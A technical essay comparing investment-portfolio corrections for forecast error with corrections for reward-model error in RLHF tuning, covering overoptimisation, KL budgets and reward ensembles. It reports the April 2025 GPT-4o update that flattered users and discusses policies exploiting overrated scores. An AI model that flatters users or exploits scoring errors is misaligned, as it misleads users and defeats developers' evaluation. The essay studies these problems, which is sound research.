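But the answers have to come from different prompts. Tang and colleagues separate the noise caused by having few prompts from the noise caused by sampling few answers to each. If both sources have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.10. With the same 10,000 answers spread over 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.014.

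Using more prompts does not reduce bias in the judge. Suppose the tuned model is worse by 0.05 standard deviations, but the judge overrates it by 0.10 because of its confident tone. The test shows an improvement of 0.05. The t-statistic is 2 with 1,600 prompts and 5 with 10,000, so the extra data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Adding judges helps only as far as their errors differ, just as adding stocks helps only as far as the bets are independent. If the biases of ten judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their verdicts reduces the error about as much as using 1.8 independent judges. Combining several reward models as a correction during tuning has the same limit.

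Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a method Anthropic used to detect overoptimisation. The company split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a policy against one and scored it with both. A growing gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. But if the people comparing answers consistently preferred flattering ones, the two scores would rise together.

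OpenAI had a shared bias of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said. As Lambert recounts, the training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users preferred it in comparison tests. Some expert testers said that it felt off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

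A fund's owner has less of this problem, because the return is what the owner wants and no judge's taste can inflate it. The nearest equivalent for a developer is evidence from people who can check more than the usual judge does, for example by looking up the sources or running the code. A few hundred such comparisons are enough for a useful estimate, since with 400 the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points.

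## Allowing for errors in the score

A manager who knows a forecast contains errors has to decide how much less to trade on it. They may act on only a fraction of the forecast, combine it with a prior belief, restrict their positions or plan for the worst case. Each correction has a counterpart in tuning, although some behave quite differently there.

### Why optimisers magnify errors

Mean-variance optimisation, the method behind the formula for the best active position, weighs expected return against variance. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, found it understandable that many professional investors showed little interest in the method, because it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. It puts the most money into assets whose returns the manager has overestimated, just as the top-scoring answer tends to be one whose score is too high. *Error Maximization*,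 a book chapter, adds that the method also favours assets whose risk the manager has underestimated, and that including more asset classes usually makes the problem worse.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example. Two stocks both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the manager mistakenly estimates the first stock's expected return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the fund in it and −535% in the second.

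This happens because buying one stock and selling the other has a volatility of only 2.8%, so a false advantage of one point looks like an almost safe profit. Bourgeron and colleagues show that, for assets regrouped into uncorrelated combinations, the optimal position in each combination is its forecast return divided by its variance. The optimiser therefore concentrates on the combinations with the least variance.

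Investors disagree about how much this matters. In a 2019 comment, Michaud reports that Kritzman had dismissed "error maximization" as hype, and the chapter *Error Maximization* lists the hypersensitivity of optimised portfolios as a fallacy. The two-stock example gives both sides some support. The weights are absurd, but the fund still earns 8% on average, because both stocks do. The manager is worse off only in that volatility is 26% instead of 20% and the average return is below the 14.4% expected.

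Exponential reweighting does not single out near-identical pairs in this way, because KL does not depend on how answers' rewards move together. It magnifies every error in a score gap by the same factor, $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a false gap of 0.2 points between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of one over the other by 7.4. Such an error is harmless between paraphrases but harmful when it favours a worse answer.

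### Equal weighting as a hurdle

The simplest way to avoid forecasting errors is to make no forecasts and put the same amount in every asset. The published version of the same study, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared equal weighting with 14 more sophisticated rules on seven datasets. None of them was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, turnover or the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio.

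In the 2006 draft, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated returns and covariances each month from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolios and recorded the next month's return. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for mean-variance optimisation and equal weighting on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
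| Country indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The gap between the first two columns is the loss due to estimation error. The best-performing rules mostly ignored return forecasts and used only the covariances, usually with a ban on short sales.

The draft also derives how much data optimisation needs. If the manager knows the covariances and has to estimate only expected returns, optimisation beats equal weighting on average once the number of months exceeds

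$$\frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{\text{equal}}^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of assets, $S_*$ the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and $S_{\text{equal}}$ that of equal weights. With values of 0.15 and 0.12, typical of American stocks, 25 assets require 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 months. When the manager also has to estimate the covariances, DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, which is 250 and 500 years. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

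Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no rule beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but more rules than before did so in some cases. Plain optimisation had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on the size, value and factor portfolios, against 0.19 for equal weights. On industry portfolios, its ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal weights.

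DeMiguel and colleagues propose equal weighting as a benchmark that a more complicated rule should beat, not as a recommended strategy. For a developer, suitable benchmarks are the untuned reference and the best of a few of its answers. Tuning should beat the untuned reference more easily than portfolio optimisation beats equal weighting, because reward models usually carry a much stronger signal than forecasts of stock returns. If the score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.6, the true reward accounts for 36% of the variance in the score, compared with a corresponding share of 0.25% for a stock-picking signal with an IC of 0.05.

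### How far to scale back

A manager who only partly trusts a forecast can hold a fraction of the position it suggests. Kan and Zhou (2005) derive the best fraction in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*. They study portfolios of risky assets and cash, but the algebra is the same for active positions.

The manager knows the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and forecasts each return by its average over $T$ years. The forecasts $\hat\mu$ are right on average, and their errors have covariance $\Sigma/T$. The naive position treats them as exact: $\hat x = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu$. If the manager holds a multiple $c$ of it, then on average

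$$\text{gain} = \frac{c\,\theta^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{risk penalty} = \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}\left(\theta^2 + \frac{N}{T}\right).$$

Here $\theta^2 = \mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is the squared information ratio that a manager with perfect knowledge of the expected returns $\mu$ could reach. The errors do not change the average gain, because they are as often too high as too low. But they make the positions larger, and each of the $N$ assets adds $1/T$ to the term in brackets. Gain minus penalty is largest at

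$$c^* = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + N/T}.$$

With 100 assets, 20 years of data and an excellent true information ratio of 0.5, $\theta^2$ = 0.25 and $N/T$ = 5, so the manager should hold 0.25 / 5.25, or about 5%, of the naive position. The full naive position would have about 4.6 times the tracking error that a perfectly informed manager would choose, nearly all of it due to estimation errors. Kan and Zhou point out that when $\theta^2$ is below $N/T$, an investor does better to hold no position than the naive one. In this example, the manager would need 400 years of data for the naive position to break even.

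The formula is hard to apply because the manager does not know $\theta$. The squared information ratio measured on the same data averages $\theta^2 + N/T$, here 5.25, which corresponds to an information ratio of 2.3 when the true value is 0.5. Subtracting $N/T$ removes the bias but can leave a negative estimate.

Estimated covariances contain errors too. Kan and Zhou's correction for these multiplies $c^*$ by a further 0.82 with 10 assets and 120 months of data, and by 0.32 with 50 assets. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (1999), in *On Portfolio Optimization*, found a correlation of only 34% between stocks' past covariances and those over the next 36 months. Even so, using past covariances to minimise the variance of a 250-stock portfolio reduced its volatility to 12.9%, from 16.6% with equal weights. Perfect foresight would have reduced it to 6.9%. Chan and colleagues also note that minimising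 tracking error is less sensitive to some of these errors than minimising total risk, because a fund that matches its benchmark's exposure to a common factor does not need to forecast that factor's volatility.

If a tracking-error cap determines the size of the position, multiplying every forecast by 5% changes nothing, because the manager still uses the whole cap. The owner then has to correct by lowering the cap instead. Likewise, if a developer trains to a fixed KL budget, dividing every score by ten leads to the same policy.

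### The same correction for a KL penalty

Kan and Zhou do not discuss language models, so the following version is an adaptation made for this comparison. Let the score be $\hat r = r + e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. Across the reference's answers to a prompt, $r$ has variance $V$ and $e$ has variance $E$. The calculation assumes that

- errors are uncorrelated with the true reward across those answers
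- the policy stays close to the reference
- drift causes a real loss of $\beta$ per nat, so that $\beta$ would be the right coefficient for a perfect score
- $V$ and $E$ are the same for every prompt.

Now multiply the score by $c$ before tuning. For small changes, reweighting by $e^{c\hat r/\beta}$ raises the average true reward by $c/\beta$ times the covariance of $r$ and $\hat r$, which is $V$. The KL is half the variance of the exponent. The net benefit is therefore

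$$\frac{cV}{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{c^2(V+E)}{2\beta^2} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(cV - \frac{c^2(V+E)}{2}\right),$$

which is largest at

$$c^* = \frac{V}{V+E}.$$

Multiplying the score by $c^*$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c^*$. If the error has as much variance as the true reward, the developer should double $\beta$. The table gives the results for $V$ = $E$ = 1 and a real loss of 0.5 points per nat. These results are exact at any distance from the reference when the true reward and the error are both normally distributed.

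| | $\beta$ in training | True gain | KL (nats) | True gain minus loss from drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noisy score, uncorrected | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Noisy score, corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the correction, the policy spends half its KL on chasing errors, and the loss from drift cancels the whole gain.

The structure matches the fund's. In the imaginary market where answer $i$ has variance $1/(2\pi_{\text{ref}}(i))$, the true reward's squared information ratio is $2V$ and the error's is $2E$. The factor also equals $\rho^2$, so if the score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.6, $\beta$ should be about 2.8 times as large.

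The third assumption is the most doubtful, because ordinary noise is no reason to raise $\beta$ if drift does no harm in itself.

The first assumption is easier to drop. If errors and true reward are correlated, the best multiple is the covariance of $r$ and $\hat r$ divided by the variance of $\hat r$. This is the slope of a regression of true reward on score. A developer can estimate it by sampling pairs of answers to the same prompt from the reference and having a stronger judge rate them. If a one-point gap in the score goes with an average gap of 0.4 points in the judge's ratings, the best multiple is 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by 2.5.

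### Combining the forecast with a prior

The factor $c^*$ shrinks every forecast in the same proportion. The Black-Litterman model, which Goldman Sachs developed in the early 1990s, corrects each forecast according to the manager's confidence in it. It starts from the returns that the market portfolio implies and treats the manager's forecasts, or views, as noisy evidence that those returns are wrong.

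Stock A in the three-stock example had an implied return of 5.4% above cash, and a manager now forecasts 9.4%. The manager's prior uncertainty about A's expected return has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Bayes' rule moves the estimate $2^2/(2^2+4^2)$, or one fifth, of the way from 5.4% to 9.4%, so the revised expectation is 6.2%. This fraction is the factor $V/(V+E)$ again, with the prior variance as $V$ and the forecast error's variance as $E$.

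The model also revises the expected returns of the other stocks. If the prior uncertainties have the same correlations as the returns, good news about A raises the expected returns of B and C by 0.4 points each. At the risk aversion that the benchmark implies, the manager adds 11% of A and leaves B and C alone. An optimiser that used the 9.4% for A but kept the implied returns for B and C would buy 83% more of A and sell 28% of each of the others. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (1999) explains that, in general, the best portfolio is the market portfolio plus a portfolio for each view, with a weight that grows as the investor becomes more confident in that view.

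Bourgeron and colleagues attribute part of the model's stability to having a benchmark at all, and see a tracking-error limit as a similar form of regularisation. They also warn that the model keeps the main weaknesses of mean-variance optimisation, because it changes the method only slightly.

A KL penalty has a similar-looking Bayesian interpretation. In the formula $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the reference acts as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits this view to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues. But this prior concerns which answers the model should give, whereas the Black-Litterman prior concerns how much each asset will earn. A developer can therefore accept the Bayesian interpretation without allowing for errors in the reward.

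The Bayesian calculation can push in the wrong direction by favoring answers whose rewards are uncertain. It averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards $r$. If those rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is the same as for a certain reward of $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an uncertain answer receives a bonus of one point, because the exponential gives more weight to high rewards than to low ones.

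Shrinking each answer's score according to its own error variance matches Black-Litterman more closely. Suppose the true rewards for a prompt have a variance of 1. An ordinary answer scores 1 point above average with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 3 points above average with an error variance of 4. Shrinkage reduces the first score to 0.8 and the second to 0.6, so the ordinary answer now ranks higher. Raising $\beta$ cannot reverse the ranking, because it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor.

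### Constraints that work as corrections

Many funds are not allowed to sell short, and in theory this rule cannot improve the best achievable result. In *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, Jagannathan and Ma (2002) found that it can still make a portfolio safer, even when the truly best portfolio would contain short positions, because it offsets some of the estimation error.

For example, if the two stocks with a correlation of 0.99 have forecasts of 9% and 8%, a manager who may not sell short puts everything in the first stock. An unconstrained manager would choose the same portfolio if the second forecast were 8.91%, so the ban on short selling has the same effect as shrinking the false gap from 1 percentage point to 0.09. With the ban, the fund's volatility is 20%, close to the best possible, instead of 26%.

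Jagannathan and Ma studied portfolios that minimise variance, where the constraint adjusts the covariances instead. In *A Note on “Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios”*, Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang restate the result that the constrained portfolio is exactly the unconstrained one for a modified covariance matrix. With short sales banned, simple covariance estimates from monthly data worked as well as more elaborate ones. This did not fully hold for minimising tracking error, where daily data still helped.

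A constraint of this kind helps only while the errors are large. In simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, a ban on short sales improved mean-variance portfolios estimated from little historical data and harmed those estimated from a lot of it.

A developer can impose a similar constraint by limiting how much more likely tuning can make any answer. If no answer may become more than $K$ times as likely as under the reference, the best policy is the one that unconstrained tuning would produce if the score were capped at some level. The developer does not need to know which high scores are errors.

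Best-of-$n$ selection cannot make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Exponential reweighting with the same KL as best-of-16 makes an answer scoring four standard deviations above average about 340 times as likely, but its average score is only slightly higher. If the most extreme scores are mostly errors, the limit in best-of-$n$ therefore removes much of the danger while giving up little average score. It does little about common answers whose scores are too high.

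### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation replaces the single forecast with a set of plausible values and looks for the portfolio with the best worst-case result across that set. *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2021) explains that the shape of the set matters a great deal.

A *box* gives each forecast its own range. Suppose the three-stock fund's forecasts are averages over 20 years, so that each has a standard error of 30% / √20, or 6.7 points. If every forecast can be wrong by that much in the unfavourable direction, active positions of +10%, −5% and −5% could earn 0.20 × 6.7 = 1.3 points less than the forecast gain of 0.55 points. This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that A does worse than forecast while B and C both do better, although the three stocks tend to move together.

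An *ellipsoid* allows for the correlations. It contains all return vectors $\mu$ for which $(\mu-\hat\mu)^\top Q^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu) \le \Gamma^2$, where $Q$ is the covariance of the forecasting errors and $\Gamma$ sets the size. The worst case for a position $x$ is then

$$\hat\mu^\top x - \Gamma\sqrt{x^\top Q x}.$$

With $Q = \Sigma/T$, the deduction is $\Gamma\tau/\sqrt{T}$. For the three-stock fund with $\Gamma$ = 1, it is 2.6 / √20 = 0.58 points, slightly more than the forecast gain, so the manager should not hold these positions at all.

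Since the gain is $\text{IR} \times \tau$, the general condition for trading is $\text{IR} \times \sqrt{T} > \Gamma$. This is the t-test for a manager's record, with $\Gamma$ as the required t-statistic. Above the threshold, the best tracking error is $(\text{IR} - \Gamma/\sqrt{T})/(2\lambda)$, so the position for a measured ratio of 0.5 over 20 years is 55% of the naive one. Unlike scaling back, which always leaves some position, this robust rule can reduce it to zero.

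Ghahtarani and colleagues report that many practitioners still find robust optimisation too conservative. One proposed remedy is to offset every downward adjustment of a forecast with upward adjustments to others. Some robust rules are also less distinctive than they appear. DeMiguel and colleagues describe one that amounts to a weighted average of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, with more weight on the minimum-variance portfolio as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

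### Reward ensembles and uncertainty penalties

To apply a worst-case rule to tuning, a developer needs to estimate how uncertain each score is. A single reward model gives only the score itself, so researchers often train several and compare their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

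Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the developer's belief $p$ about an answer's reward with a worse distribution $Q$, but who pays $\beta$ per nat for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

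This is the tuning problem with the sign reversed, so the solution reweights the belief by $e^{-r/\beta}$. If the belief is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reweighting moves it down by $\sigma^2/\beta$, at a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Adding the adversary's cost gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} + \beta\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

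When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the effective reward is the mean score in the ensemble. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary's changes become unrestricted, and the effective reward is the lowest score. Between these limits, the variance rule applies when the scores follow a bell curve.

The table applies the formula to two answers scored by five reward models. The ordinary answer gets 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The suspicious answer gets 3 from four models and 0 from the fifth.

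| $\beta$ | Ordinary answer, exact | Suspicious answer, exact | Suspicious answer, $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.40 | −1.20 |
| Near zero | 1.80 | 0.00 | No lower limit |

The suspicious answer ranks first by mean score, but at $\beta$ = 1 the order is reversed. At $\beta$ = 0.25 the bell-curve formula lowers the suspicious answer's score too much, to −1.20, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues describe the same flaw in an ensemble of ten models.

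They still recommend the bell-curve formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to single low scores and tends to understate the correction. But the variance is hard to estimate. With $K$ models, its relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five models, 47% for ten and 20% for 50.

Tuning can make this worse. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variance among five models' scores will be less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. A policy that tries many answers will find some whose scores are highly uncertain but happen to be similar across the five models, and training will make those answers more common. The selection that inflates the winning score can therefore also make its penalty too small.

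The formula also needs well-calibrated reward models. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method gives a comparison the same label whether people found it nearly even or obvious. They suggest training on degrees of preference instead.

A per-answer penalty also differs from a fund's risk penalty because it doesn't account for diversification. The fund's penalty, $\lambda x^\top\Sigma x$, falls when the manager spreads money over stocks whose risks are independent. If a policy divides its probability equally among ten answers with independent errors of variance 1, the variance of the average error falls to 0.1, but the deduction for each answer is still based on a variance of 1. The constraint that Banerjee and colleagues proposed uses the covariances of the errors, so it does account for diversification.

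Uncertainty does not always justify a penalty. If $\mu$ is the developer's best estimate of an answer's true reward, after any shrinkage, a policy's expected true reward depends only on $\mu$. Any further deduction for uncertainty then reflects caution or distrust of the estimate. Such a deduction can be reasonable when a bad answer would do lasting harm, but a developer who only wants the highest average reward should first correct the estimates.

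### Errors that the ensemble shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles helped but that their members could fail in the same way. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, and each model's error consists of a shared part with variance 0.75 and a separate part with variance 0.25. Even a very large ensemble shows an error variance of only 0.25, so the uncertainty penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Estimating the scale-back factor from the models' agreement also understates the error, because the correlation between two models' scores equals $V/(V+E)$ only if all their errors are separate. Here the correlation is 0.875, so $\beta$ would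 be raised by 14%, but the correct factor is 0.5, which would double it.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, saved computing power by training an ensemble of small add-ons to a common base model instead of separate reward models. Random starting points did not produce good estimates of uncertainty, and they attributed this to a lack of diversity among the add-ons. They therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the add-ons' parameters apart.

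This can reduce similarity that comes from the training process, but not errors that come from the data, such as a preference for flattery learned from the people who compared the answers. Regressing a stronger judge's ratings on the scores gives a slope that reflects both shared and separate errors, except those the judge also makes.

### Counting the same risk twice

Most methods with an uncertainty penalty also keep the KL penalty. If the KL penalty exists because scores become unreliable far from the reference, both terms correct for the same errors.

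The method of Zhai and colleagues shows how this can happen. They begin with a penalty on distance from the distribution that produced the reward model's training data. Nobody can calculate that distance exactly, so they use disagreement among reward models instead, reasoning that unfamiliar answers should cause more of it. The final objective contains both this term and the original KL penalty. They justify the added term by arguing that the KL penalty can miss bad answers that the reward model overrates. Such an answer receives no KL penalty if the tuned policy has made it no more likely than the reference did, and training may then reinforce it.

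The KL penalty and the penalty on disagreement between reward models respond to different things. A habitual opening phrase can add a lot of KL without causing disagreement about quality, while a common answer that some reward models overrate causes disagreement but adds little KL. The penalties overlap most on rare answers that the reward models have not learned to score.

In the bell-curve example with $V$ = $E$ = 1, the right correction doubles $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 and gives a net benefit of 0.5. A developer who doubles $\beta$ and also halves the scores gets 0.375, a quarter less. With no correction, the net benefit is zero. In general, using $k$ times the best multiple of the score, or of a fund's naive position, gives $2k - k^2$ times the best possible net benefit. Being too cautious by a factor of two therefore loses much less than being too bold by the same factor, provided that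 distance from the reference does real harm.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both penalties but say that the two values could differ. With a shared $\beta$, a developer who lowers it to give the policy more freedom would, oddly, also drive the policy away from uncertain answers. An answer's weight relative to the reference is $e^{\mu/\beta - \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the mean-score term in the exponent and quadruples the uncertainty term. An answer with $\mu$ = 1 and $\sigma$ = 1 has an exponent of +0.5 at $\beta$ = 1, zero at 0.5 and −4 at 0.25.

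Separate coefficients avoid this, and the developer can set each using different evidence. A stronger judge's ratings can be used to set the correction for errors, and the measured effect of drift on abilities the score does not cover can be used to set the KL coefficient. If that effect is too small to measure, the developer can choose the two coefficients together by comparing the judge's ratings of policies from short trial runs.

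## Setting the size of the budget

Even after correcting for errors, someone has to choose the size of the budget. A fund's owner can base a tracking-error limit on the manager's skill, the loss the fund can tolerate, or the freedom the manager already has. A developer can adapt each of these methods to a KL budget. A developer can also tune the same model to many distances from its reference and compare the results, whereas a fund can't rerun the same years with different limits.

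### Skill and tolerable loss

The skill-based method sets the budget at the best tracking error, $\tau = \text{IR}/(2\lambda)$. Some writers define $\lambda$ so that the penalty is $\lambda\tau^2/2$, which changes the formula to $\text{IR}/\lambda$. Under either definition, halving the IR halves the budget.

This sensitivity is a problem because owners rarely know the IR accurately. Over 20 years, a measured IR has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, so a measured value of 0.4 is consistent with true values from about zero to 0.85. With the three-stock fund's $\lambda$ of 4.1, that range gives budgets from zero to 10%. The scale-back factor lowers the budget to allow for this uncertainty but does not remove it. The owner also has to decide how much return to require for each unit of variance, which is hard to do directly.

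It is easier to name a loss. Suppose the fund should fall more than $L$ behind its benchmark in only one year out of 20. On the bell curve, such a year is at least 1.645 standard deviations below average. The average is $\text{IR} \times \tau$, so the shortfall is $1.645\tau - \text{IR} \times \tau$. Setting this equal to $L$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{L}{1.645 - \text{IR}}.$$

| Information ratio | Budget from skill, $\lambda$ = 4.1 | Budget from loss, $L$ = 2% |
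|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.9% | 1.6% |

Halving the IR from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the loss-based budget only from 1.6% to 1.4%. The method therefore suits an owner who is unsure how skilled the manager is. But it also gives 1.2% to a manager with no skill, who would add risk and fees but no expected excess return. The loss-based figure works better as a ceiling, with the owner using evidence of skill to decide how much of it the manager should use.

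The method also depends on an accurate forecast of tracking error. In the study by Qian and Hua, actual tracking errors averaged 1.54 times their target. At that ratio, a fund with a budget of 1.6% and an expected gain of 0.64 points would have a one-in-twenty shortfall of 3.4% instead of 2%. A one-in-twenty year has a 40% chance of occurring at least once in ten years, so an owner who would dismiss the manager after a single bad year should base the budget on a rarer shortfall.

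The skill-based method has a KL version. If drift does real harm of $\beta$ per nat, the net benefit is $\rho\,\sigma_{\text{true}}\sqrt{2\kappa} - \beta\kappa$, which is largest at

$$\kappa = \frac{\rho^2\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the KL budget is 0.72 nats if the correlation between score and true reward is 0.6, and 0.18 nats if it is 0.3. Halving the correlation divides the budget by four because KL behaves like a squared tracking error. As before, these budgets apply only if drift is harmful in itself.

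The loss-based method is harder to adapt, because tracking error has the same unit as the loss and KL does not.

### Budgeting the drawdown first

An owner may care more about the whole fund's losses than about its shortfall against the benchmark. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (Alankar, Maymin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fund's board begin with the largest *drawdown*, or fall in value, that the fund could bear over any twelve months without having to sell. Most of this allowance goes to the benchmark, and the rest goes to the manager's active positions.

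A fund can add the possible loss from its active positions to the possible loss from its equities, instead of assuming that the two partly cancel, because most risky assets fall together in a crisis. If the board can bear a fall of 30% and equities could lose 50%, a fund with 60% in equities has no room for active losses. Reserving 5 percentage points of the tolerable fall for active positions reduces the equity share to (30 − 5) / 50, or 50%.

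They propose that the manager then vary active risk over time. They simulated several rules on American stocks and bonds from the end of 2003 to early 2026, with a benchmark of 70% equities and 30% bonds. One rule sets a floor a fixed fraction below the fund's highest value of the past year, and moves money from equities to bonds as the fund's value approaches that floor. A second version also returns to equities faster once market volatility has fallen from its peak.

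| Rule | Return per year | Worst twelve-month fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the benchmark | 8.9% | 38% |
| Floor | 10.5% | 38% |
| Floor with faster return to equities | 11.2% | 38% |
| Cut equities to 30% after a 20% loss and stay there | 5.6% | 30% |

The floor rule held about 97% in equities on average, so much of its extra return came from holding more stocks during a period when stocks did well. When Alankar and four colleagues reshuffled blocks of the historical data, the simple floor's advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero. The version with the faster return kept an average advantage of 2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 4.2. But they had fitted its settings to the recoveries after 2008 and 2020, and the reshuffled data contained the same recoveries. All five disclose that they work for Janus Henderson, which sells dynamic strategies of this kind. Independent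 tests on other countries' markets would be more convincing.

Starting from the loss is useful even without the trading rules. A developer could set the largest acceptable drop on tests of abilities that the score does not cover, such as one point on a coding test, and accept whatever KL results. This is easier for a developer than for a fund, because the developer can measure the drop before release and go back to an earlier version of the model, whereas a fund cannot undo a loss.

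### Starting from present practice

An owner can also set the budget by starting from the freedom that managers already have. For example, CalPERS, California's public pension fund, had been setting a target for each asset class, with a permitted range around it. In *Asset Liability Management*, a November 2025 paper for the fund's investment committee, staff proposed replacing these targets with a reference portfolio of 75% equities and 25% bonds, plus a single limit on active risk, which is tracking error for the whole fund.

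They converted the existing ranges and other discretion into one figure, about 450 basis points, or 4.5 percentage points. The fund was using about 230, and they expected it to use between 250 and 350 under the new system. They recommended a limit of 400, which they briefly justified as reasonable given "where the portfolio is today and our long run risk tolerance". In June, CalPERS had put the maximum at about 450 and current use at 200 to 250.

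The board approved the change that November, with implementation planned by July 2026, according to CIO's *CalPERS Board Votes to Approve Total Portfolio Approach*. CalPERS's *Total Fund Policy Review* (2026) confirms that the committee adopted the reference portfolio and an active risk limit, and proposes rewriting the fund's policies to match.

The staff did not derive the 400-basis-point limit from an estimate of skill or a tolerable shortfall. Under the earlier formulas, an owner with a $\lambda$ of 4.1 would need to expect an IR of 0.33 to justify using the whole limit, compared with 0.19 for the 230 basis points already in use. If active management added nothing on average, a fund at the limit would fall at least 6.6% behind its reference in one year out of 20, or at least $39 billion on a fund of about $590 billion.

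If the budget starts from existing practice, the organisation will already have worked under a similar limit. But a limit that was too loose or too tight before will probably remain so. The number also depends on the reference. CalPERS's reference contains only listed equities and bonds, so every private investment counts as active risk. Another fund with private investments in its benchmark could hold the same assets and report much less active risk.

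Developers do something similar when they reuse the KL or the coefficient from an earlier model, but a distance that is safe for one model can be too large for another, even within the same family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for varied answers. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family overoptimised severely at similar KL.

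### Measuring where the true reward peaks

A developer can tune to several distances and measure the true reward at each, rather than copy a number. Gao and colleagues established this approach in 2022. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score during training.

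Write $d$ for the square root of the KL. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The first term is the square-root gain, and the second is the damage from optimising against an imperfect score. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

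Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the true reward peaks. The formulas also show how much true reward a developer loses by choosing a different distance.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | $(a/2b)^2$ | $e^{2(a/b - 1)}$ |
| Share of the best gain at half that KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the best gain at twice that KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak | 7.4 times the peak |

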